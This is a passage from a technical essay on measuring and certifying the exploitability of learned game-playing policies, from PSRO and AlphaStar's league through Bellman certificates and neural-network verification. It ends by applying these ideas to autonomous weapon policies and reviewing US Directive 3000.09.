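In practice, double oracle and PSRO often find strong strategies within tens or hundreds of rounds, but Zhang and Sandholm proved that these methods can take exponentially long. Their main example is a game in which two players each pick a whole number from 0 to n − 1. The player with the higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. Equal numbers tie.

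The only equilibrium is for both players to pick n − 1. If both start with 0, the best response is 1, which wins 2 points. The best response to 1 is 2, and so on up to n − 1. Exploitability stays at 2 until the players reach n − 1, so it doesn't show how close they are to the equilibrium.

A game like this can have a short description. Players can enter their numbers in binary, one digit at a time, and the rules only need to distinguish whether the numbers are equal so far, might still differ by one, or differ by more. Twenty digits allow 1,048,576 numbers, and with random starting numbers, double oracle would need about 350,000 rounds or more on average.

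A better training mixture wouldn't solve the problem. If the highest number in the pool is M, the best response to any mixture of the pool is at most M + 1. Anytime PSRO would therefore raise M by at most 1 per round, and Global PSRO, which adds two policies per round, would be at most about twice as fast. A less accurate learner might raise M faster by accident, since any number above M also wins.

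In this example, the players choose without seeing each other's earlier digits. For some kinds of game, the proof needs conditions that are much less natural. Zhang and Sandholm also have a zero-sum example with a small game tree and no hidden information, but double oracle is slow there only if the starting strategies and every tie between equally good options are chosen as unhelpfully as possible. The example no longer works if the method adds only strategies that improve the result by some minimum amount. Versions of double oracle that combine parts of strategies instead of whole ones need a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the game tree.

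### AlphaStar's league

The best-known population method trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, chose league training because plain self-play can chase cycles indefinitely. Every agent started from a network that had learned to imitate human games. The league then trained twelve agents, in three roles:

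- **Three main agents**, one for each of the game's races, played against all past versions of the league's agents as well as against one another. These were the policies intended for use.
- **Three main exploiters** played only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- **Six league exploiters** played against all past versions, to find weaknesses shared by the whole league.

The training program regularly added frozen copies of the agents to the league, which eventually contained almost 900 players. It chose most of a main agent's opponents in proportion to how often they beat that agent. If three past players beat the agent in 60%, 30% and 10% of games, it would meet them in the ratio 6:3:1. Unlike standard PSRO, this rule doesn't require computing an equilibrium of the payoff matrix. The program reset the exploiters to the human-imitating network from time to time, so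 that they would find new strategies. Each of the twelve agents trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's TPU chips.

Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of the exploiters in shorter runs, using one map and one race:

| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With league exploiters too | 1824 | 62% |

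The last column compares whole leagues, and Vinyals and colleagues use it as a measure of exploitability. It covers only the players in those leagues, so it misses any strategy that none of them found. By this limited measure, both kinds of exploiter clearly helped.

A second experiment used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1519, almost as high as the 1540 of a method that split its games between self-play and past opponents. But its lowest win rate against any of its past versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the combined method. Two methods that trained only against past versions forgot less than plain self-play, with lowest win rates of about 70%, but their ratings were just 1143 and 1273.

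In the full league, an equilibrium over all the players put most of its weight on recent ones, which Vinyals and colleagues read as a sign that training was not going in circles. Over time, the main agents also did better against separate test agents that followed particular human strategies, and the main exploiters became less successful. Vinyals and colleagues take both results as evidence that the main agents were becoming more robust. The exploiters' decline is the weaker evidence, because their win rate can fall when the main agents have fewer weaknesses or when the remaining ones are harder to find.

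*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* supports the second possibility. It reports that exploiters trained towards specific goals were much better than AlphaStar-style exploiters at finding weaknesses in the main agent and the league. A smaller league may also explore less. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt to reproduce the method with one main agent and four exploiters, generating games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. The agent kept improving, but the league's strategies remained very similar to one another during five days of training.

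AlphaStar then played people on the game's official server, where it ranked above 99.8% of human players. Some of them still beat it, and Vinyals and colleagues note a perfect record in only one pairing of races, Protoss against Terran, based on few games. The final agents played 30 games with each race under anonymous accounts, so their opponents had little chance to find a weakness and exploit it in later games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly test how well AlphaStar would resist exploitation under repeated play. DeepMind (2019) published all the replays, but a replay only shows how the agents responded to the strategies used in that game, so anyone who suspects a weakness has to play the agent again to check.

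### When no exploiter wins

A PSRO run usually stops after a fixed number of rounds, when the estimated gain from a new policy falls below a threshold, or when training finds no policy that gains. The last condition most resembles that of double oracle, which stops when an exact calculation covering every strategy in the game finds no improvement. In PSRO, however, it shows only that one learning algorithm, with one budget, failed to find an improvement, so a better policy may still exist.

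Suppose the learner in rock-paper-scissors never tries scissors. When the pool contains rock and paper, the equilibrium is paper, and the best response the learner can find is also paper, which ties. The run stops with an estimated exploitability of zero, but the true exploitability is 1. Bighashdel and colleagues report the term "resource-bounded" equilibrium for such a result, which means only that "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE" (a Nash equilibrium).

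Repeating the search many times can still fail to find the missing strategy. If each training run has a 1% chance of finding it, 100 independent runs will all miss it with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. In a real game, nobody knows the chance for each run, and it may be zero for a particular algorithm. Runs that share a network design and a starting point also aren't independent, so they tend to miss the same strategies.

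The exploiters used in training are also poorly suited to the final test, because the policy has already learned to beat them. It is better to freeze the mixture or policy that will be deployed, then attack it with new exploiters that have a larger budget and, ideally, use a different method. Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek did part of this in games with continuous movement, such as a chase between two teams. They trained three new opponents for each side from different random starts, gave each 100,000 games instead of the 50,000 allowed in each PSRO round, and used the best of the three. The result still only estimates a lower bound on NashConv, since a fourth opponent might have won more.

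## Proving an upper bound on exploitability

A policy that has won 300 matches in a row against one opponent can still lose every match against another. If it loses to the test opponent with probability p in each match, its chance of playing 300 matches without a loss is (1 − p)^300. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%, so a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy loses to that opponent at most about 1% of the time. Playing 3,000 matches without a loss would lower the limit to about 0.1%. Neither limit applies to other opponents. KataGo, for example, had passed all the ordinary tests before an exploiter beat it in 97% of games.

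An upper bound on exploitability needs a proof that covers every opponent. Adding random opponents may not help much. If a policy loses only to one particular sequence of 20 two-way choices, a random opponent will play that sequence about once in 1,048,576 games.

### The Bellman inequality

When the policy is fixed, the attacker faces a one-player problem. Suppose for now that the attacker can see the state of the game, and that the game always ends after a limited number of moves. Let U be a function that gives every state a number. At the end of the game, U must be at least the attacker's payoff. Everywhere else, it must satisfy the Bellman inequality:

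U(s) ≥ Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × U(s′), for every state s and every attacker action a

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′, which already includes the policy's own choices. If the inequality holds in every state, no attacker can get an average payoff above U's starting value, because the expected value of U can't rise from one move to the next and U is at least the payoff at the end.

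U can come from any source, including a guess or the output of a neural network, because the proof consists of checking the inequality.

In a made-up game with four states, an intruder starts Outside, tries to reach the Yard by climbing the wall or using the gate, and then tries the left or right door. The game ends when the intruder is Inside, which scores +1, or Caught, which scores −1. The guard catches 10% of intruders who climb the wall and 30% of those who use the gate. Its policy is to wait behind the left door in 60% of games and the right door in 40%. An intruder who picks the unguarded door gets in.

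Suppose someone proposes U = 0.1 for Outside and 0.2 for Yard, with +1 for Inside and −1 for Caught. The check has four lines:

| State | Action | Expected U after the action | U of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Wall | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.1 |
| Outside | Gate | 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.16 | 0.1 |
| Yard | Left door | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Yard | Right door | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.2 |

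No action raises U in expectation, so no intruder can average more than 0.1 against this guard. The best intruder averages 0.08, so the bound is valid but slightly loose. If the proposed value for Yard were 0.1, the right door would break the inequality, and the proof would fail even though the other three lines still held.

If both players choose doors at random with equal probability, the intruder averages −0.1, which is the game value. This guard therefore loses 0.18 relative to perfect play, and the certificate proves that it loses at most 0.2. If no opponent can average more than B₁ in the first seat or B₂ in the second, the game value cancels and

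Exploitability ≤ (B₁ + B₂) / 2

### An attacker who sees everything

The Yard counts as one state because the intruder has learned nothing about the guard by then. Suppose instead that the intruder hears a noise that comes from the guard's door 80% of the time. After a noise on the left, the chance that the guard is at the left door rises from 60% to 0.48/0.56, or 86%. If the intruder always chooses the door the noise didn't come from, it averages 0.6 from the Yard and 0.44 from Outside. The Yard is now two states, one for each noise, and a second noise would make four possible histories.

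A tester can avoid this growth by letting the attacker see everything. An intruder who can see the guard always picks the free door, so U is 1 for Yard and 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8 for Outside. The bound of 0.8 is valid however much the intruder hears, because an attacker can always ignore extra information. But for an intruder who hears nothing, the bound is ten times the true figure. The method works best when hidden information matters little. It matters more in Kuhn poker, where the bound was far too high.

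### Solving all or part of a game

An exact best-response calculation also proves an upper bound on exploitability, and it is feasible for games as large as limit hold'em. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, showed that such a bound can be proved even when most of a game is left unexplored. Their program expands part of the game tree and stops at positions where it has only lower and upper bounds on the final payoff. To check a pair of strategies, it computes each player's best response in the explored part, assuming that player gets the best payoff within those bounds at every unexplored position. This gives an upper bound on NashConv that holds however the players act in the unexplored parts. Checking takes time proportional to the size of the explored part.

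They tested the method on small games and found proofs of zero exploitability in all of them. The largest finite game was a version of Goofspiel with 8.5 million positions. After they removed unnecessary positions from its proof, 16% of the game's positions remained. A version of Leduc poker with 13 card ranks allowed unlimited raises, so its game tree was infinite. The program never had to explore more than 12 raises in a row, and the trimmed proof had 105,769 positions.

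Some games have no small proof of low exploitability. Zhang and Sandholm's example is a repeated game of matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails and one wins if the coins match. After each round, only one player learns what the other chose. Any proof of low exploitability in this game must include nearly the whole game tree. Even when a small proof exists, finding the smallest one, or one close to the smallest, is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

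These proofs cover strategies that the program built itself, and those strategies often never use large parts of the tree. A neural network usually gives every action some probability, so leaving any branch out of a proof about its policy can loosen the bound. If payoffs lie between −1 and +1, omitting a branch that the policy and chance reach with probability q loosens one seat's bound by up to 2q. The total effect is small for a few rare branches but can be large for millions of them. Zhang and Sandholm leave open how to construct the smallest proof for a given strategy.

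The method can also work without access to a game's rules, as in some war games and financial simulations. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (2020), by the same two researchers, obtains bounds that hold with high probability using only a simulator that plays games from start to finish. The algorithm's distance from equilibrium shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T rounds, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

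### Regret bounds

Some equilibrium-finding algorithms provide a bound as they run. Suppose two policies play T rounds of self-play and change after each round. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned in total by using the best single strategy against the same sequence of opponents. For player 1,

R₁ = max over σ₁ of Σₜ [u(σ₁, π₂ᵗ) − u(π₁ᵗ, π₂ᵗ)]

and R₂ is the same quantity for player 2. Now let each player deploy its average policy, which picks one of the T rounds at random before each game and uses that round's policy throughout. The payoffs that the players actually received cancel when the two regrets are added, which leaves

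Exploitability = (R₁ + R₂) / (2T)

For example, suppose both players choose rock in the first round of rock-paper-scissors and paper in the second. Both rounds are ties, but always playing paper would have earned each player 1 point. Each player's regret is therefore 1, so the exploitability of the average policy is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. A direct calculation gives the same value, since paper earns an average of 0.5 against an even mixture of rock and paper.

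For counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard theorem limits how fast regret can grow, which gives

Exploitability ≤ Δ × N × √A / (2√T)

Here Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs, N is the number of information states for both players together, and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. In Kuhn poker, Δ is 4, N is 12 and A is 2, so the formula guarantees an exploitability of at most 0.01 chips after about 11.5 million rounds. In limit hold'em, guaranteeing 1 mBB/h would take more than 10^32 rounds, even if Δ were only one big blind. In practice the algorithm reaches low exploitability in far fewer rounds, but the formula can't be used to prove that it has.

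Using the regrets from the actual run gives a much tighter bound, but the algorithm then has to track every information state. Zhang and Sandholm point out that guarantees for methods that sample the game are meaningless unless those methods visit at least as many information states as the game contains. The bound also applies only to the exact average policy, so a neural network trained to imitate that average needs a separate proof.

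### Pursuit and evasion

In a chase, positions and speeds change continuously, so the states can't be checked one by one. Hamilton-Jacobi methods use a continuous-time version of the Bellman inequality. Let g(x) be positive when state x is safe for the evader, and let V(τ, x) be the lowest value g reaches over the next τ seconds if both sides play perfectly. The evader can stay safe for those τ seconds exactly when V(τ, x) is positive.

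Suppose a pursuer with a top speed of 1.5 chases an evader with a top speed of 1 along a straight road, and a gap of 1 or less counts as capture. The gap x can shrink by 0.5 a second, so

V(τ, x) = x − 1 − 0.5τ

With 10 seconds left, the evader is safe only if the gap is more than 6.

A function W gives a valid proof of safety if it never exceeds g and satisfies

∂W/∂τ ≤ max over u of min over d of ∇W · f(x, u, d)

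everywhere. Here u is the evader's control, d is the pursuer's, and f gives the resulting motion. Any such W is at most V, so the evader is safe wherever W is positive. In the road example, W = x − 1 − cτ passes the test if c is at least 0.5. With c = 0.6, the proof is cautious and requires a gap of more than 7. With c = 0.4, the inequality fails, and W wrongly counts a gap of 5.5 as safe although the pursuer could close it in 9 seconds. To test a fixed evader, the tester replaces the maximum over u with the action that the evader's policy takes.

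The usual way to compute V stores its values on a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) solved a three-dimensional game between two aircraft on a grid with 81 points per dimension, or 531,441 points in total. At the same resolution, six dimensions would need 2.8 × 10^11 points, or about 2.3 terabytes to store V at a single moment, and ten would need more than 10^19 points. Exact methods can handle more dimensions if the motion splits into self-contained parts.

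Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V. The usual training penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network may classify unsafe states as safe. Givens and colleagues instead train W to satisfy the inequality with a margin. In tests with 3 to 13 dimensions, their method misclassified fewer unsafe states and caused fewer collisions than two earlier methods.

They also prove a correction for a network that slightly violates the inequality. If the left side exceeds the right by at most δ in every state, then W > δT proves safety over T seconds. For the faulty function with c = 0.4, δ is 0.1, so over 10 seconds the evader needs W > 1, which again means a gap of more than 6. But δ must hold in every state, and as Givens and colleagues acknowledge, a finite sample of states can only give a probabilistic estimate of it, so the 13-dimensional results come from testing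 rather than proof.

The same is true of work with more dimensions:

- *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports training on pursuit games with up to 50 dimensions, where the remaining errors were larger than in smaller games.
- *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) judges a 10-dimensional game with two pursuers by how often they catch the evader, which is a match result.
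- Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Contract2Reach*, tested a 40-dimensional system with no opponent. They prove that their exact calculation converges to the right answer, but the proof doesn't cover the trained network.

### Verifying neural networks

Neural-network verifiers can check an inequality over a whole region instead of a sample of points. A verifier calculates limits on each unit's output for all inputs in the region, and splits the problem into cases if the limits are too loose. For example, a network might add max(0, x) and max(0, −x), for x between −1 and 1. Each term can be as large as 1, so the first limit on the sum is 2. If the verifier then splits the range at zero, one term is zero in each half and the other is at most 1, which proves that the sum never exceeds 1.

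A verifier could check a Bellman certificate in the same way. Suppose U and the policy are neural networks and the game's rules involve no chance. The tester combines U, the policy and the rules into one network that takes the state and the attacker's action as inputs and outputs U(s) − U(s′). If the verifier proves that this output is never negative, the inequality holds everywhere. The verifier must also check that U is at least the attacker's payoff wherever the game ends.

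An annual competition gives an idea of what these tools can handle. Eight teams entered in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven entered in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest set of problems, which include:

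| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Small pixel changes don't alter an image's label |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Collision warnings for aircraft follow set rules |
| Cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A controlled system that starts safe stays safe |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | A controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable |

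The largest network, VGGNet16, is an image classifier, and each question about it concerns small changes to one image. Cersyve is closer to what an exploitability proof needs, because its networks combine the controller with the system's motion and its proof must cover the whole bounded state space. Those networks are tens of thousands of times smaller than VGGNet16, and including an opponent's actions would add inputs.

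Proofs about small changes to an image can also be slow. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 checks on six image classifiers, run with the tool that won the 2026 competition. About 5% of the checks were still unresolved after 1,000 seconds each, and for one classifier 14% were.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or claimed a violation without a valid example. The winning tool did so once, compared with 955 times for an early prototype. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, which can change the answer in borderline cases. The organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that another program can check.

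### What makes these proofs hard

If the attacker sees the full state, linear programming finds the attacker's best result in time that grows polynomially with the number of states. If some information is hidden, the problem is partially observed, and the attacker must act on probabilities over the possible states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that such problems are PSPACE-complete even with a limited number of moves, which makes them at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers generally believe that the worst cases take exponential time. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable when the number of moves has no limit, so no program can give the right answer for every game.

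These results are consistent with the exact calculations in poker. Those calculations take time roughly proportional to the size of the game tree, and a game with a short description can have an exponentially large tree. In the intruder game, 20 noises would produce more than a million possible histories.

The results also concern the worst case, and a particular policy may be much easier to analyse. For example, an attacker facing the always-call policy in Kuhn poker doesn't need to track changing probabilities.

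Verifying a neural network is also hard in the worst case, even without hidden information. One of the competition's problem sets converts 3-SAT formulas into small networks with a single hidden layer. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, and a solution is a set of values that satisfies all of them. The network has an input that violates the property being checked exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly determine whether any 3-SAT formula has a solution, which no known method can do.

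### Errors in the simulator

A proof about a simulator applies to the real game only if the two are close enough. Let u be the real average result for a pair of policies and û the simulated one, and suppose they differ by at most d for every pair. Then

max over σ₁ of u(σ₁, π₂) ≤ max over σ₁ of û(σ₁, π₂) + d

The same argument applies to the other seat, so NashConv is off by at most 2d and exploitability by at most d. The loss in a single seat depends on the game value, which may also be off by up to d, so one-seat exploitability can be off by up to 2d. If a certificate proves that exploitability is at most 0.05 in the simulator and d is 0.02, the real exploitability is at most 0.07.

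*Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (2019) proves a similar result about how much a player can gain by changing strategy. If no player can gain more than γ in the simulator, no player can gain more than γ + 2d in the real game. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) applies the same reasoning to payoff matrices estimated from sampled games.

Small errors can add up over a long game. Suppose that at each step, the simulator's probability for any set of next states is off by at most η. After H steps, the probability of any set of complete courses of play is off by at most Hη. With payoffs between −1 and +1, d is then at most 2Hη. An error of 0.001 per step gives a limit of 0.2 after 100 steps. After 1,000 steps the limit is 2, which guarantees nothing because no two results can differ by more than that.

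Estimating d from data is difficult because it must hold for every pair of policies. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024) gives a formula for how many games each pair must play for all the estimated payoffs to be accurate at once. With 100 policies in each seat and payoffs between −1 and +1, each pair must play about 64,500 games to get every average within 0.02 of its true value with 95% confidence. That is 645 million games in total, and they cover only the listed policies, which may not include the attacker's best response.

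Givens and colleagues prove that if a certificate W satisfies its inequality with a margin of ε, it remains valid when errors in the model change the right-hand side by up to ε. In the road example, c = 0.6 leaves a margin of 0.1, so the proof still holds if the pursuer's top speed is really 1.6 but fails if it is 1.7.

Such a margin does not cover actions missing from the simulator. Suppose the simulator contains rock, paper and scissors, but real opponents can also choose "well", which beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. The simulator gives the right result for all nine pairs of its actions, so a tester would measure d as zero. The uniform mixture of rock, paper and scissors has zero exploitability in the simulator, but in the real game, well earns an average of (1 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3 per round against it.

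The derivation of the error bound fails at its first step because the maximum on the left includes policies that use unlisted actions, while the maximum on the right excludes them. û is undefined for those policies, so no d bounds the difference. A tester could assume the worst possible payoff whenever an opponent takes an unlisted action, but if opponents can take such actions from the start, the bound is the worst payoff in the game. Poker bots had a milder form of this problem when opponents used bet sizes missing from the bots' simplified games.

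### Estimating exploitability from past games

Records of real games avoid the simulator's errors but are incomplete. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Abe and Kaneko, 2021) estimates a policy's exploitability from games that other policies played. The simplest method weights each recorded game by the probability of its actions under the pair of policies being evaluated, divided by their probability under the policies that played it. The weighted average of the results estimates how the evaluated pair would have done. The method then searches possible attackers for the one with the highest estimate.

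The weights multiply from move to move, so they can become huge. If each action is at most twice as likely under the new policies, a 20-move game can have a weight of up to 1,048,576, and a few games can dominate the estimate. Abe and Kaneko reduce this problem by combining the weights with a learned model of the game. In a two-round version of rock-paper-scissors, the typical error after 1,000 recorded games fell from 15.5 with the simple method to about 4.4 with theirs. They also used their method to select policies in a soccer game on a 4×5 grid.

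Under certain conditions, the error provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded games. One condition is that the set of attackers searched includes the best response. Otherwise, the method measures only the exploitability within that set, which may be far below the true figure. Another is that the weights are bounded, so the recorded players must sometimes have taken every action the attacker might use. If they never took a particular action, calculating its weight would mean dividing by zero. More games without that action would still give no estimate of what it could win.

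## Certifying a learned weapon policy

A certificate for a weapon policy would be a proof about a written description of combat, so its value depends on how well that description matches real fighting. The rules of poker define what each player can see and do, but a military opponent isn't bound by such rules, so whoever writes the certificate has to choose and state the limits it assumes on what the opponent can see and do.

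### What the certificate has to state

The central claim is short:

average payoff of σ against π in game G ≤ B, for every opponent σ in the set Σ

Most of the work is defining the symbols. The policy π is everything that chooses the weapon's actions, including the network, any search it does, its source of randomness, and the human operator if one must approve each shot. Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can recognise and track targets by themselves, but Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision to engage. A certificate for the software alone would therefore describe a different policy from the one in use.

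The game G specifies what each side can sense and do, how an engagement starts and ends, and what each result is worth. Its rules must still make sense when the situation changes. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then search for the individual tanks. Until someone settles that question, the legal actions in G are undefined, so a proof can't begin.

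Σ is the set of opponents that the bound covers. Removing opponents from the set can only lower the bound, so a tester could reach almost any figure by leaving out the most dangerous ones. The tester therefore has to justify each exclusion in the certificate.

The certificate must also state what the opponent is assumed to know. Exploitability is measured against an opponent that knows the policy completely but can't predict its random choices. The second condition is easy to overlook, but an opponent who could predict the random numbers behind the uniform mixture in rock-paper-scissors would win every round.

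The certificate should expire if the policy, the weapon or the expected opponents change, or if someone finds an exploiter that does better against the policy than the certified bound allows. It should also expire on a fixed date, even if nobody has noticed a change.

### A simulated air engagement

Suppose a policy flies a simulated aircraft against another of the same type. A fight lasts up to five minutes, and each side makes ten decisions a second, or at most 3,000 in total. The aircraft start in mirrored positions, so the game value is zero. The opponent scores +1 for shooting down the policy's aircraft, −1 for losing its own, and 0 otherwise. The policy's exploitability is therefore the highest average score that any opponent can achieve against it. The certificate bounds this at 0.1, so an opponent could expect at most ten more wins than losses in 100 fights.

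The table fills in the certificate with invented figures. "Provable" means that a proof or program could settle the entry, "testable" means that experiments can provide evidence for or against it, and "assumed" means that someone must judge it.

| Entry | What the certificate states | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | One network file with a recorded checksum, plus its random-number generator | Provable |
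| Sensors | Both sides receive exact positions, speeds and headings | Provable in the simulator; assumed for real aircraft |
| Actions | Steer, change thrust or fire, within fixed limits | Provable in the simulator; assumed for real aircraft |
| Rules | Mirrored start, five-minute limit, flat ground, no wind | Provable in the simulator; assumed for real fights |
| Payoff | +1, −1 or 0, with no account of fuel, bystanders or later fights | Assumed |
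| Opponents | Every policy that uses the listed sensors and actions | Assumed to include all real opponents |
| Opponent's knowledge | Everything except the policy's future random choices | Testable |
| Bound | Exploitability of at most 0.1 | Provable in principle |
| Simulator error | Real and simulated averages differ by at most d | Testable for flights on record; assumed for the rest |
| Expiry | Any change to the entries above, an exploiter that averages more than 0.1, or 12 months | Testable |

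Proving the bound by exact calculation would take far too much computation. A basic model needs about seven numbers for each aircraft: three for position, three for velocity and one for roll. Over flat ground, the fight is the same wherever it takes place and whichever compass direction it faces, which removes three of the 14 numbers and leaves 11. At the resolution that Givens and colleagues used for their three-dimensional game, an 11-dimensional grid would need about 10^21 points.

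A neural network could supply a candidate bound without a grid, but a verifier would have to check the Bellman inequality across all 11 dimensions and every opponent action. The most similar problems in the 2026 verification competition had two to six inputs. The entry can be proved in principle, but no known method has proved a bound of this kind for a learned air-combat policy.

The simulator's accuracy is a separate obstacle. If its errors add up in the worst possible way over 3,000 steps, the probabilities at each step must be correct to within about 1 in 60,000 to keep d below 0.1. Errors may partly cancel in practice, but a certificate can't rely on that.

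Disproving the certificate would be much easier. If an exploiter averaged 0.15 over 10,000 new fights, the margin of error would be at most 0.02, and the claim of 0.1 would almost certainly be false.

### What official rules require

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It covers armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions and excludes mines, cyber capabilities and unarmed platforms. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

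Adaptive opponents make this standard more demanding than a set of matches against fixed ones, but it still isn't a worst-case standard. The words "realistic and practicable" restrict Σ without defining it, and "sufficient confidence" doesn't specify a bound or how hard testers must search for an exploit. One evaluator could train exploiters for months, another could ask pilots to try a few responses, and both could claim to have followed the rule. The directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets none itself.

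The directive is also mainly concerned with unintended engagements rather than exploitability. These are uses of force against people or objects that commanders didn't intend to target. The directive's definition of failure includes the effects of jamming, decoys and other enemy countermeasures, but minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. A policy could hit the wrong target often or never, whether it wins or loses most of its fights.

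The directive's rules on changes come closer to what a certificate needs. Three senior officials must approve most fully autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Testers must also check that software changes haven't weakened critical safety features. The directive also requires systems to be quick to reprogram so that engineers can correct unwanted behaviour. That is sensible, but each correction creates a new policy that an existing certificate wouldn't cover.

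Little is known about how reviewers apply these standards. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review (Breaking Defense, 2023). The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* entry records a provision on notification of such waivers. The department declined to comment on particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

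### Revisions and other countries' rules

The 2023 text may soon be out of date. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. No update was publicly known by early December 2026, though the department could have issued one without publishing it.

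The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing and verifying national security AI, and plans for an AI test range. Those methods might measure robustness, which the memorandum defines as maintaining performance under "a variety of circumstances", including some outside the system's intended operating conditions. A system could perform well in many different tests and still have one serious weakness, so a worst-case standard would have to cover every circumstance within a stated set.

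Congress is also considering changes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House bill would extend the directive to mission planning. The Senate version is more detailed and leaves less to the Pentagon's judgement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but it was unclear whether it would become law.

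Allied principles are similarly general. NATO's 2021 principles for military AI call for testing and assurance within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. Britain's 2022 principles require AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Neither gives a numerical limit on losses to a worst-case opponent. In September 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on a text about autonomous weapons and the limits that should apply to them, but it was still unpublished in late October, according to the Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. No publicly known official document sets a worst-case standard.

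The US military plans to give contests more weight when it buys autonomous systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October 2026 letter in which two officials wrote that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems the military expands and which it drops. Contests can reveal faults that don't appear in a simulator, such as a sensor that fails in rain. But if strategies form cycles, the winner depends partly on who enters. The organisers could reduce this problem by reserving some of the budget for teams to train exploiters against the winner.

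### What air-combat tests have measured

The best-known results for learned air-combat policies come from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In its 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, programs from eight teams fought one another in simulated F-16s, using only guns and knowing the opponent's exact position. The winning program, from Heron Systems, then won all five of its fights against an experienced F-16 pilot.

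Five straight wins are weak evidence even about that one pilot. A program with a true win rate of 55% would win all five about 5% of the time. The pilot also had only five fights to find a weakness, while the exploiters that beat KataGo trained on huge numbers of games against a frozen copy of it. Heron's program made aggressive head-on gun attacks, which US Air Force training rules restrict because of the risk of collision. It might have flown differently under a payoff that penalised near misses.

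In 2023, learned policies flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. DARPA presented the flights as evidence that such software could fly safely at close range and didn't publish a win record. Neither DARPA programme is known to have published exploitability figures or results from an exploiter trained against a frozen policy.

Rudolph and colleagues list aerial combat among the applications of learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle and counterfactual regret minimisation, which are designed to reduce exploitability. They cite He et al. (2023) and Wang et al. (2024) but report no results from either study, and the exact calculations in their own comparison cover only board and dice games. PSRO did poorly in that comparison, so training with one of these methods isn't evidence of low exploitability.

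Figures for fielded weapons are mostly success rates. The Hindustan Times reports that a Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, claims its guidance module raises drones' hit rates two to five times. The newspaper also describes tests in which drones had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without a pilot's help. Such tests help buyers compare products, but a hit rate is an average over the targets and conditions encountered, and it could fall sharply when opponents respond.

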